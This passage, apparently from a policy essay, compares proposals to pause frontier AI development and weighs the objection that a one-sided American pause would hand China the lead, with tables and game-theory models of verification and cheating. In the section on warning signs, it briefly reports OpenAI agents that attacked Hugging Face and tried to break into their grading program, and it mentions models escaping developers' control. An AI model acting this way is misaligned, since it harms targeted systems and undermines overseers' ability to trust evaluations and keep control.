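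Despite its name, this supply-chain pause has little in common with the one-sided pause that critics attack, because a single company or government would make the decision but the chip shortage would affect American and Chinese developers alike. PauseAI overstates how complete the pause would be. Existing chips would keep running, and America has far more of them than China, while Chinese chipmakers would continue production. According to an estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei would need 25 years at its 2026 output to match what Nvidia makes in one. Huawei would surely expand production and get there much sooner, but America would still lose its lead more slowly under a supply-chain pause than under a ban on American training runs.

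### Two statements that leave out China

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

The sentence sets these conditions for ending the prohibition but none for starting it, and it doesn't mention countries, treaties or inspectors. A diplomat negotiating with Beijing could cite it, and so could a senator who wanted Congress to ban the work in America next year. Some signatories would probably support only a deal with Beijing and others both approaches, so the signatures don't show how many would accept a ban that applied only to America.

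The superintelligence statement is narrower than the 2023 letter about GPT-4 in one way, because it would let companies keep training better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. A country that adopted the prohibition alone might lose nothing for a while. But once the best models got close to superintelligence, a Chinese refusal to stop would matter more than it would have in 2023, because America would be stopping just before the capability that its politicians most fear China will get first. The statement therefore needs a plan for such a refusal more than the letter did.

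The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for even less. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress.

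MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes employees asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan describes these tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Nobody has to stop development in the meantime, so China gains no time. The objection that America would lose its lead could apply later, if America used the tools and China did not.

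This may be why people who worry a lot about China could support the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the day after it appeared. Earlier that month, as Willison notes, Anthropic's chief executive had again warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. The two positions are consistent, because someone who would never let America stop alone has a good reason to want tools that would let it stop together with China.

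### The texts compared

| Text | Date | Who must stop | Does one side's pause depend on the others stopping? | Who checks | If others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter | March 2023 | All labs training systems beyond GPT-4 | Should include "all key actors", but this is not a stated condition | Must be verifiable; no inspector named | Governments impose a moratorium; no plan for a foreign refusal |
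| Yudkowsky, *TIME* article | March 2023 | Everyone, including militaries | No; America might go first | Governments track chips | Air strikes on forbidden data centres |
| PauseAI, proposal (2024 and 2025 versions) | October 2024, February 2025 | All countries by treaty; individual countries "right now" | Not to begin; a long pause must be global | New international agency | Not covered in the proposal; PauseAI elsewhere suggests sanctions and, in extreme cases, force |
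| Yudkowsky and Soares, book and draft treaty | 2025 | Members of the treaty | Yes; enough major powers must be willing | International supervision | No AI chips for outsiders; "Protective Actions" |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not covered |
| da Rui and Fournes, for PauseAI | 2026 | All countries, by binding treaty | Yes, for any lasting pause | A permanent international body | Make staying out politically and economically costly |
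| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | Nobody yet | No pause requested | An international effort would develop the tools | Not covered |

None of these texts proposes that America stop permanently while China continues. Alexander is therefore right about what the best-known advocates want, and critics who describe their goal as a one-sided American pause misrepresent them. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt new AI computing capacity only in the United States, is much closer to what critics describe than anything in the table.

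The texts differ on what should happen first, more than Alexander suggests. Only the book and its draft treaty clearly make a country's pause depend on other major powers, though PauseAI's leaders now come close to the same position. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky accepted that America might pause first, and PauseAI encouraged it to in its 2024 and 2025 proposals. Readers of either could correctly conclude that the writer would welcome an American pause before China had agreed to anything.

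The open letter and the Statement on Superintelligence are harder to judge, because their wording fits both a one-sided pause and a verified mutual one. It would be unfair to count their signatories as supporters of stopping alone. But advocates can't use these texts to dismiss the lose-to-China objection. Neither text has a provision for China refusing to pause, so the objection remains partly unanswered. The signatories never agreed on whether America would stop anyway in that case.

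Adding a sentence that says the pause takes effect only when China's does would fix this. Campaigners have understandable reasons to leave it out. Short statements attract more signatures when they avoid details on which supporters disagree, and people who believe the danger is close want their own government to act now. A strict condition also lets China block an American pause by refusing to pause, the kind of veto that PauseAI wanted to avoid in 2025. If campaigners accept that veto, America keeps its lead but there may never be a pause. Otherwise they need another way to stop China from continuing, and the only ones in these texts are withholding chips, economic sanctions and force.

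## Calls for one country or company to stop first

Some politicians and campaigners want America to stop without waiting for China, and the lose-to-China objection applies directly to them. The most prominent is Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August 2026 and told them to "pause AI development" (Sanders, 2026). He pointed out that all three companies had recently lost control of models, and that someone had just used AI to create new viruses for the first time.

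Sanders based his demand on the companies' own promises. In 2025, Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce, and OpenAI had promised to halt at a similar point until it had strong safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to pause whenever its ability to build bigger models outpaced its safety procedures. Sanders said that AI had now reached the critical threshold, but the promises left that judgement to the companies (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building*, 2026).

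OpenAI's own tests gave Sanders some support. A week earlier, the company had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. But delaying a release is a much smaller step than the one he wanted, since a company can keep building new models in the meantime.

Sanders did not say how long the pause should last or what would end it, and he did not mention China. He also did not write to Google or xAI, which build frontier models too. If the three companies had paused, they would have fallen behind American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

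Sanders cited the July letter from AI company employees as a call for "a pause button". But the employees had asked for tools to slow the whole frontier. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they explained that every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who signed, added that the plan "works only if it is done internationally". The employees share Sanders's fear, but their reasoning counts against asking three companies to stop by themselves.

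### The data centre bill

Sanders had already introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in their March announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

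The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop all work on building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States on the day it became law. Builders would have to leave sites half-finished, at least temporarily. Owners could keep running existing data centres but probably couldn't replace old chips with better ones, because the bill covers upgrades and counts server racks as part of a data centre.

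The bill would be a partial pause. It would stop American compute from growing at home, but American companies could still train new models on the chips they had and find better training methods. America would lose more of its lead with each year that Chinese companies kept adding chips.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that did all of the following:

- require the federal government to approve AI products before their release;
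- prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates with the public;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that local communities can refuse them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. None of these conditions concerns China, so the American moratorium would continue whether China shut down all its AI laboratories or doubled its data centres. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium, but without a repeal it could easily last for years.

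The evidence that the sponsors cite does not match the bill well. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Amodei as saying he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. The bill has no such condition. The sponsors also cite the 2023 open letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, whose wording leaves open what America should do if China refuses.

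### What the export clause would change

The same bill would ban American exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would also cover resale from one foreign country to another. This is the sponsors' main answer to the lose-to-China objection. The Washington Free Beacon quotes their claim that the bill would stop a global race to be first to eliminate jobs or build a catastrophic AI.

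The clause makes the bill's effects less one-sided. It would prevent American companies from avoiding the moratorium by shipping their chips to new data centres abroad. It would also deny Chinese companies the best hardware. This would matter a lot if the US government were about to allow sales of advanced chips to China, but if it had already blocked those sales, the clause would add little beyond a stricter law against resale.

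However, China could still continue with its own chips. Huawei produces so much less computing power than Nvidia that China would need years to match America's existing data centres, but America would be adding no capacity at home while Chinese chipmakers expanded. The clause would also harm American allies more than China, because most of them have no comparable chip industry.

The test for receiving chips is also strange, because a country could meet it without having to stop building anything. It would only need to pass the required laws on product approval, workers and data centres. China could in principle pass such laws, buy American chips and expand its data centres while Congress was still debating the American versions. The United States would fail its own test until Congress passed them.

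A clause tying exports to a matching pause would put more pressure on China to stop. But America would still be bound if China refused, unless the sponsors also made the American moratorium depend on China's response. The bill lets the energy secretary inspect American data centres and demand documents, but it provides no way to check on work in other countries.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more direct pause. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and stop other advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

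The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and it names export controls as another way to prevent other countries from building it, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. This answers the lose-to-China objection better than the data centre bill does, because it would commit America to negotiate. But the domestic pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one, and it would end when the American regulator was ready, regardless of how the talks went.

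The permanent ban could also take effect sooner than its name suggests. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include a system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator who read that definition strictly might apply it to models not far beyond today's. American companies would then have to stop permanently at roughly the level where Chinese companies could overtake them.

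Some employees of the leading companies support the bill anyway. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the most likely result of the current course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that has little reason to value an American lead, but with only an American ban, Chinese developers could still cause the same catastrophe later.

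### Could an American pause slow everyone?

Some campaigners argue that an American pause would make the world safer even if China carried on. They reason that rivals copy American research, so if America published no new advances and released no better models, other countries would have to make the same discoveries themselves, which would take longer.

Anthropic's complaints about distillation support this argument. If Chinese companies gain as much from training on the outputs of American models as Anthropic believes, they would lose a valuable source of progress once those models stopped improving. But they could keep copying until they drew level, so the slowdown would come mostly after America had lost its lead. So the argument is a reason to think a one-sided pause would delay dangerous AI, but not that America would stay ahead. Whether the delay would be worth losing the lead depends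 on how much longer Chinese developers would need on their own, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Some people also argue on moral grounds that each developer should refuse to advance a dangerous technology, whatever others do. On this view, the danger is already too great to wait for a treaty, so people should stop first and settle the technical details afterwards. This argument could persuade an engineer to resign, but it is less likely to persuade a government, which has to answer for what happens to its citizens if another country builds the technology.

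The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants America to pause first, but for a more limited purpose. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development. America's lead is far shorter than that, so China would have to join. The project therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

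This plan accepts that the lead objection limits how long America can wait. Neither bill does, because each makes the end of the American pause depend on American legislation or regulation.

### Anthropic's promise and its delay

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so by August Sanders was holding the company to a promise it no longer made. Amodei wrote in his November essay that he opposes a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he wrote, "we would stop".

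That is a much weaker commitment than the one from 2023, which required Anthropic to pause whenever safety work fell behind, even if the company expected it to catch up eventually. Now the company would stop only if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

A reader's comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives a simple version of the case against a company stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful company quits, it leaves the work to developers who are more likely to fail. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that quitting would gain no useful time and would not lead anyone else to be more careful. If a company's decision to stop alarmed governments enough to raise the other developers' chance above 80%, stopping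 would be the better choice. The argument also depends on the company being right that it is the careful one, and its competitors may believe the same about themselves.

Anthropic has since taken two smaller steps without waiting for others. It delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

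The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), this wait could grow. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Dario Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because they want to hire the same people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This could influence OpenAI or Google, but it probably has less effect on Chinese companies, which compete less directly with Anthropic for staff. On China, he mainly argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as tighter chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second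 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators Anthropic has let in are a better safeguard, provided they can see its training plans and publish what they find.

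### How much of the lead each step would cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project expects a far smaller effect. Using its model of AI progress, it estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

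The two claims are about different things. Anthropic's next model may well arrive six weeks late, but the project assumed that the company's other research would continue during those weeks, so researchers could still find better methods and use them when pretraining began. Halting all of Anthropic's research would set the company back much more.

The 14-day wait is shorter, but the project expects it to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. The wait would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. The project's median estimates are that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the estimated delays are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. These estimates assume the rule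 starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model, and the project stresses that they are very uncertain.

The table compares these delays with a three-month American lead, roughly the gap Raschka measured, and with a six-month lead, the lower of Amodei's figures. It assumes that every leading American company takes the step and that Chinese developers keep their current pace.

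| Step | Estimated delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 2–4 weeks | 15–30% | 8–15% |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 2–5 months | 67–167% | 33–83% |
| Complete halt for a year | 12 months | 400% | 200% |

The objection about losing America's lead over China is therefore weak against Anthropic's training delay and somewhat stronger against a 14-day wait. It is a serious objection to the 60- to 90-day wait if that binds only American companies, because the wait could use up a three-month lead. Amodei's proposed law depends on America being further ahead than it appears from the public models, or on chip controls slowing China at the same time.

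The table overstates how much America would lose if only one company stopped. If Anthropic stopped completely, OpenAI and Google would still be working, and the national lead would shrink only by Anthropic's lead over them. Anthropic would lose customers and influence to American competitors long before China overtook the country. Under a bill that binds every American developer, no American competitor would be free to keep working. The halt that Sanders and Casar propose could easily last a year, since Congress would have to set up a new department and wait for it to write rules.

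The AI Futures Project's plan falls between these cases, because how much of its lead America would lose depends on how long it negotiates before giving up. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles took two and a half years of talks. If China kept building during talks that long, a three-month lead would be gone well before they ended, so America would have to set an early date for resuming or persuade China to pause during the talks.

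## Conditional and reciprocal pauses, and what they risk

A government can avoid falling behind during negotiations by promising to pause only when its rival does. If the rival refuses, neither side pauses, which seems to answer the objection that a pause would give up the lead. The approach could still fail if the condition is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been met, or if the rival signs and then cheats.

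### Stopping if the others stop

David Krueger's sequence, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, starts with the heads of the AI companies agreeing to a conditional pause. America and China then agree to one, and finally the rest of the world joins. In principle nobody has to go first, because each company could sign a promise that took effect only once the others had signed. If one refused, they would all keep working. Governments could do the same.

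Krueger says no step involves America pausing alone, but that depends on how the companies word their condition. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promised to stop when the other two did. Once all three had signed, they would stop and DeepSeek would carry on. That would be close to a one-sided American pause by private agreement. The companies could prevent this by naming the leading Chinese labs in the condition, or by promising to stop only after Washington and Beijing had made their own deal. The first step would then slow nothing down by itself, but it would show both governments that American industry was willing to pause.

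Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had both said they would support slowing down if others did, and in September 2026 an agreement between the companies briefly looked possible. Within nine hours of Amodei's essay on pacing, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct, though he thought the details needed work. Mok (2026) collects these replies in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* and warns that all these men also had financial and political reasons for what they said.

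A post on the AI Impacts blog asks why these four men, who all describe AI as a huge and imminent risk, could not agree to stop together. It concedes that they would also need China's leader to join, but asks why that would be difficult, since the CEOs could presumably call him.

One difficulty is that the four have said they support slowing down but haven't made an offer that anyone could accept. None of their replies to Amodei named a date, a type of training run or a list of companies that would have to take part. Several people can sincerely say they would stop if the others did, and still all keep going for years, because nobody has written an agreement for them to accept or refuse.

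Anthropic had gone further in June 2026 in its report *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and proposed that the leading labs develop a way to slow down or pause together. But as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) explains, Anthropic said that a lab that paused alone would achieve much less, because it would fall behind while its competitors carried on with the dangerous work. Anthropic therefore wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to verify that they had. Fudan's analysts take this to mean that both America and China would have to participate.

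This is the lead objection, stated by a company that was proposing a pause. Fudan's analysts are suspicious of the report's timing. Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing three days before the report came out and released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after. The analysts also complain that Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to join a pause itself.

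The new models are weak evidence of bad faith, because a company that promises to stop only if everyone stops is not yet bound to stop. A better test is whether it helps make the condition achievable, for example by drafting terms or letting outsiders inspect its work. Anthropic announced plans to bring officials, scientists and competitors together to discuss how a pause could work. Without such efforts, a conditional promise lets a company look responsible while doing little.

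By November, however, Amodei opposed a pause. His fear that authoritarian states would build AI first doesn't apply to a joint pause that China keeps. But his other reasons, AI's benefits and his confidence that developers can build it safely, count against any pause, so Anthropic might now reject an offer that met the conditions it set in June.

### Stopping when a danger sign appears

Other plans make the pause depend on how dangerous AI has become. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2025 paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. Governments would set a threshold for the compute used to develop a model, and any developer, corporate or military, that exceeded it would have to accept close supervision. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes,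 the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

No developer would have to stop when the treaty began. The leading developer would probably have to stop first, because it would be the first to build a model dangerous enough to fail an audit. If the order to stop applied only to that developer, Chinese labs could continue until their own models failed. They would catch up with America, but could not overtake it without breaking the treaty. An order that applied to everyone would preserve the American lead. But Beijing would then have to stop its own labs because of a danger auditors had found in an American model, and it might suspect a trick.

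The paper concludes that the treaty would be effective only if both America and China joined. To answer the lose-to-China objection fully, the treaty would also have to bind neither country until both had joined. Otherwise the institutes could order American labs to stop while Chinese labs stayed outside the system.

It is also hard to decide what risk is unacceptable. As an example of a numerical limit, the paper cites the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI, and the available numbers are personal guesses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That is roughly 1% a year, a hundred times the limit for reactors, and the accident would be far worse. If the institutes accepted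 Hubinger's guess and used anything like the reactor standard, they would have to order a pause immediately.

Wagman, a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, avoids this problem by using several warning signs instead of one number. She thinks the two governments should negotiate when to slow down, because they would never agree on how fast AI should move. They would not need to agree about censorship, surveillance or military AI, since neither government gains from a system that escapes control. She wants the signs to come well before the danger, because it may be too late to intervene once a model can copy itself and evade its operators.

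Two of her signs may have appeared already. One is rapid growth in the amount of AI research AI does by itself. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, up from less than 10% before early 2025. The other is increasingly skilled attempts to manipulate safety tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the program that graded them. If Washington and Beijing accepted this evidence, the pause would begin almost as soon as they signed the agreement.

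Experts from the two governments might disagree about whether AI had reached the warning sign that would trigger a pause. The AI researcher Gary Marcus looked at Anthropic's figures and saw only faster programming tools that people still supervised, which he considers very different from AI that improves itself. The governments would have more at stake in such a disagreement. The leading country would be tempted to deny that its models had reached the warning sign, and its rival would be tempted to insist that they had.

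A trigger still has advantages over an immediate pause. Researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause came, and nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. Many people who oppose a pause today would accept that developers should not build a system that tests show is very dangerous. The main risk is that the pause comes too late. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so governments that waited for a warning sign before starting talks would probably miss their chance. To be ready in time, they would have to sign while the danger still looked distant and they had the least reason to act.

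### Amodei's staged plan

Some steps in Amodei's plan do not depend on China. He starts with measures that one company can take alone, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is the embedded evaluators, who would check a company's commitments and report incidents. Anthropic moved first and asked governments to make its competitors follow. Its American rivals could refuse and gain a little time, but Anthropic would not have stopped training, so it would lose little of its lead.

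The bigger question is whether the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what the employees around them earn to apply for jobs at the companies they inspect. He also thinks Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. That criticism matters beyond Anthropic, because a rival government has little reason to match a commitment that a company can withdraw.

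The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI can advance without adequate checks. This step probably needs a law, because a company that refused could overtake the others. It may need one even if every company agrees, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, published in June 2026, also favours government control, on the grounds that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI.

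The third step is for America and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. In his November essay, Amodei named China and said America should keep its export controls while it negotiates. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow anyone down, but the two governments would need some way to warn each other if they used a trigger like Wagman's.

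If China refused the third step, the first two would continue, but Amodei puts a limit on them. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes it, democracies can use their lead over Chinese projects to slow down for safety, but Chinese developers could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that lead.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but thinks that America's lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Using up the whole lead would therefore provide between a quarter of the time he wants and all of it. If the lead is only three months, as Raschka's comparison of public models suggests, it would provide between an eighth and a quarter. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that slowed China down. The shortfall is much larger if Lifland is right that the work needs many years.

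Using up the whole lead on a pause would also leave no margin for error, and the size of the lead is hard to measure. Bauschard asks what America is supposed to be leading in. It might have the better model while China has more robots in its factories, and security depends on whether one country can do something the other can't defend against. By that standard, America could have more or less time than the model rankings suggest.

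Bauschard also thinks that preserving a large lead has its own dangers. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building AI that matched human intelligence, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is a reason for America to offer China a deal while the gap is still small.

### A worked example

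We can calculate when a conditional offer is worth making. Suppose both sides halting is worth 3 to us, both racing is worth 1, and halting alone is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative, and only the differences between them matter.

An unconditional pause gets us 0 if the rival keeps racing. If the rival follows with probability *p*, pausing first is worth 3*p* on average, which is better than racing only if *p* is more than one in three. It is safer to offer to halt only if the rival verifiably halts. If the rival refuses, we keep racing and get 1, the same as without the offer. The lead objection therefore gives us no reason to withhold the offer, as long as we keep working until the rival accepts.

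The risk comes from a rival that accepts and then cheats. Let *c* be the probability that a rival who signs will cheat, and *u* the probability that cheating goes uncaught. If we catch the rival, both sides go back to racing and we get 1. If we don't, we have halted alone and get 0. On average, signing is worth

3(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *u*) × 1 + *cu* × 0.

This simplifies to 3 − *c*(2 + *u*). Signing beats racing when this is more than 1, so when *c* is below 2/(2 + *u*). If 40% of cheating goes uncaught, *c* must be below 0.83. We should sign even with a rival that will probably cheat, because we would usually catch it and would then be no worse off than before.

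The answer changes if coming second is a disaster. If halting alone is worth −5 instead of 0, the limit becomes 2/(2 + 6*u*), which is 0.45 when *u* is 0.4. Signing with a rival that has a 60% chance of cheating would then be worth 0.36 on average, so we should keep racing, whereas under the first set of numbers it would be worth 1.56 and we should sign.

The table gives the highest probability of cheating at which signing is better than racing. The last column is for someone who thinks coming second would be far worse still.

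| Chance that cheating goes uncaught | Halting alone is worth 0 | Halting alone is worth −5 | Halting alone is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The dispute over conditional pauses is mostly about which row and column of the table describe our situation. If inspectors would catch all cheating before it did any harm, even someone who dreads a Chinese lead could safely sign a pause agreement. If inspectors would miss 40% of the cheating, that person should sign only with a rival that is very unlikely to cheat.

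People disagree just as much about how bad it would be to halt alone. An essay in Lawfare that calls the race misguided still accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and that the loser could face annihilation in a war. That belongs in the last column. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and examines whether America could slow down by itself. If China would struggle to overtake a paused America, halting alone might be worth almost as much as racing, and cheating would matter much less.

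The value of racing matters too. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it, might score both racing and halting alone at −5. Undetected cheating by the rival would then leave them no worse off than racing, so signing would be better if there were any chance that the rival would comply. Eliezer Yudkowsky and President Trump could therefore agree on every fact about detection and still disagree about whether to sign.

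The calculation is too simple because it treats *c* and *u* as independent. A rival that expects to get away with cheating is more likely to try it, so better detection both catches more cheating and discourages it. A rival may also cheat because it expects us to, so our own openness to inspection could lower *c* as well.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether a rival would want to cheat depends on what it could gain by racing while we paused. Game theorists describe the possibilities with two standard games.

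In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. So both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who trusts the others to stay should stay, but one who expects someone else to leave should go after a hare.

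The numbers from the example can produce either game. The only new one is the value of racing while the other side halts.

| Our choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We halt | 3 | 0 |
| We race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| We race, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

If winning the race alone is worth 5, each side wants to cheat even when it is sure the other is complying, so a promise is useless without a good chance of detection and a penalty. If winning alone is worth only 2, each side would rather comply as long as the other does, and inspections serve mainly to reassure them both.

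Many people who raise the lose-to-China objection think America is in a prisoner's dilemma. They expect whichever country gets powerful AI first to dominate the other, so China would have a strong incentive to sign a treaty and break it. Supporters of a joint pause more often describe a stag hunt. Wagman's argument depends on the premise that neither government would gain from AI it can't control. Yudkowsky believes nobody can own such a system, so he thinks winning the race is worth no more than losing it.

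Amodei holds parts of both views. He worries that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily, but he also warns that companies could lose control of their own systems. Bauschard thinks these fears conflict, because when Amodei writes about China, he assumes that AI will remain an obedient tool of whichever state builds it, an assumption he doubts elsewhere in the same essay. Both fears can still be reasonable if Amodei is unsure whether developers will keep control. But the more likely developers are to lose control, the less either country gains by cheating, and the closer the situation comes to a stag hunt.

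Trump's position fits neither game, because in both games each side prefers a joint halt to a race. Trump thinks that the danger is a hoax and that America is far ahead, so he prefers the race, and perfect verification would not change his mind.

The American and Chinese governments could also see the situation differently, or misread each other. Each might be willing to comply if the other did, but suspect that the other wanted to win alone. Both would then race, even though an agreement would have suited them both. AI Frontiers describes this assurance dilemma, which inspections could solve. Inspections would help much less if one government did want to win alone and thought it could finish before the other reacted.

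Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two sides that meet repeatedly can cooperate, because a side that cheats loses the other's future cooperation. This threat works only if both expect the contest to continue. A country that believed it was a few months from building AI that would put it permanently ahead would not care about losing that cooperation. An agreement is therefore more stable if the pause begins well before that point, which is an argument against setting Wagman's warning signs too late.

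A conditional offer must also be one the rival might accept. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An offer that China is sure to reject would be safe for America, but it would leave both countries racing.

### The nuclear testing moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried a reciprocal pause between 1958 and 1961, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without an agreed inspection system.

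At the end of March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it would stop testing, but said it would feel free to resume if America and Britain kept testing. They went ahead with the tests they had planned for that summer. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviets resumed testing at the end of September and set off two more bombs after the talks had started. Eisenhower said this released America from its promise, but he kept to it anyway, and after 3 November all three countries stopped.

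This opening gives some support to plans in which one side stops first and invites the other to follow. The Soviet halt lasted only six months, but the American president made a matching offer within five months. It also shows how little a country gives up by going first when it has just finished a round of work. The reader who asked whether Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run just after completing one had a similar suspicion.

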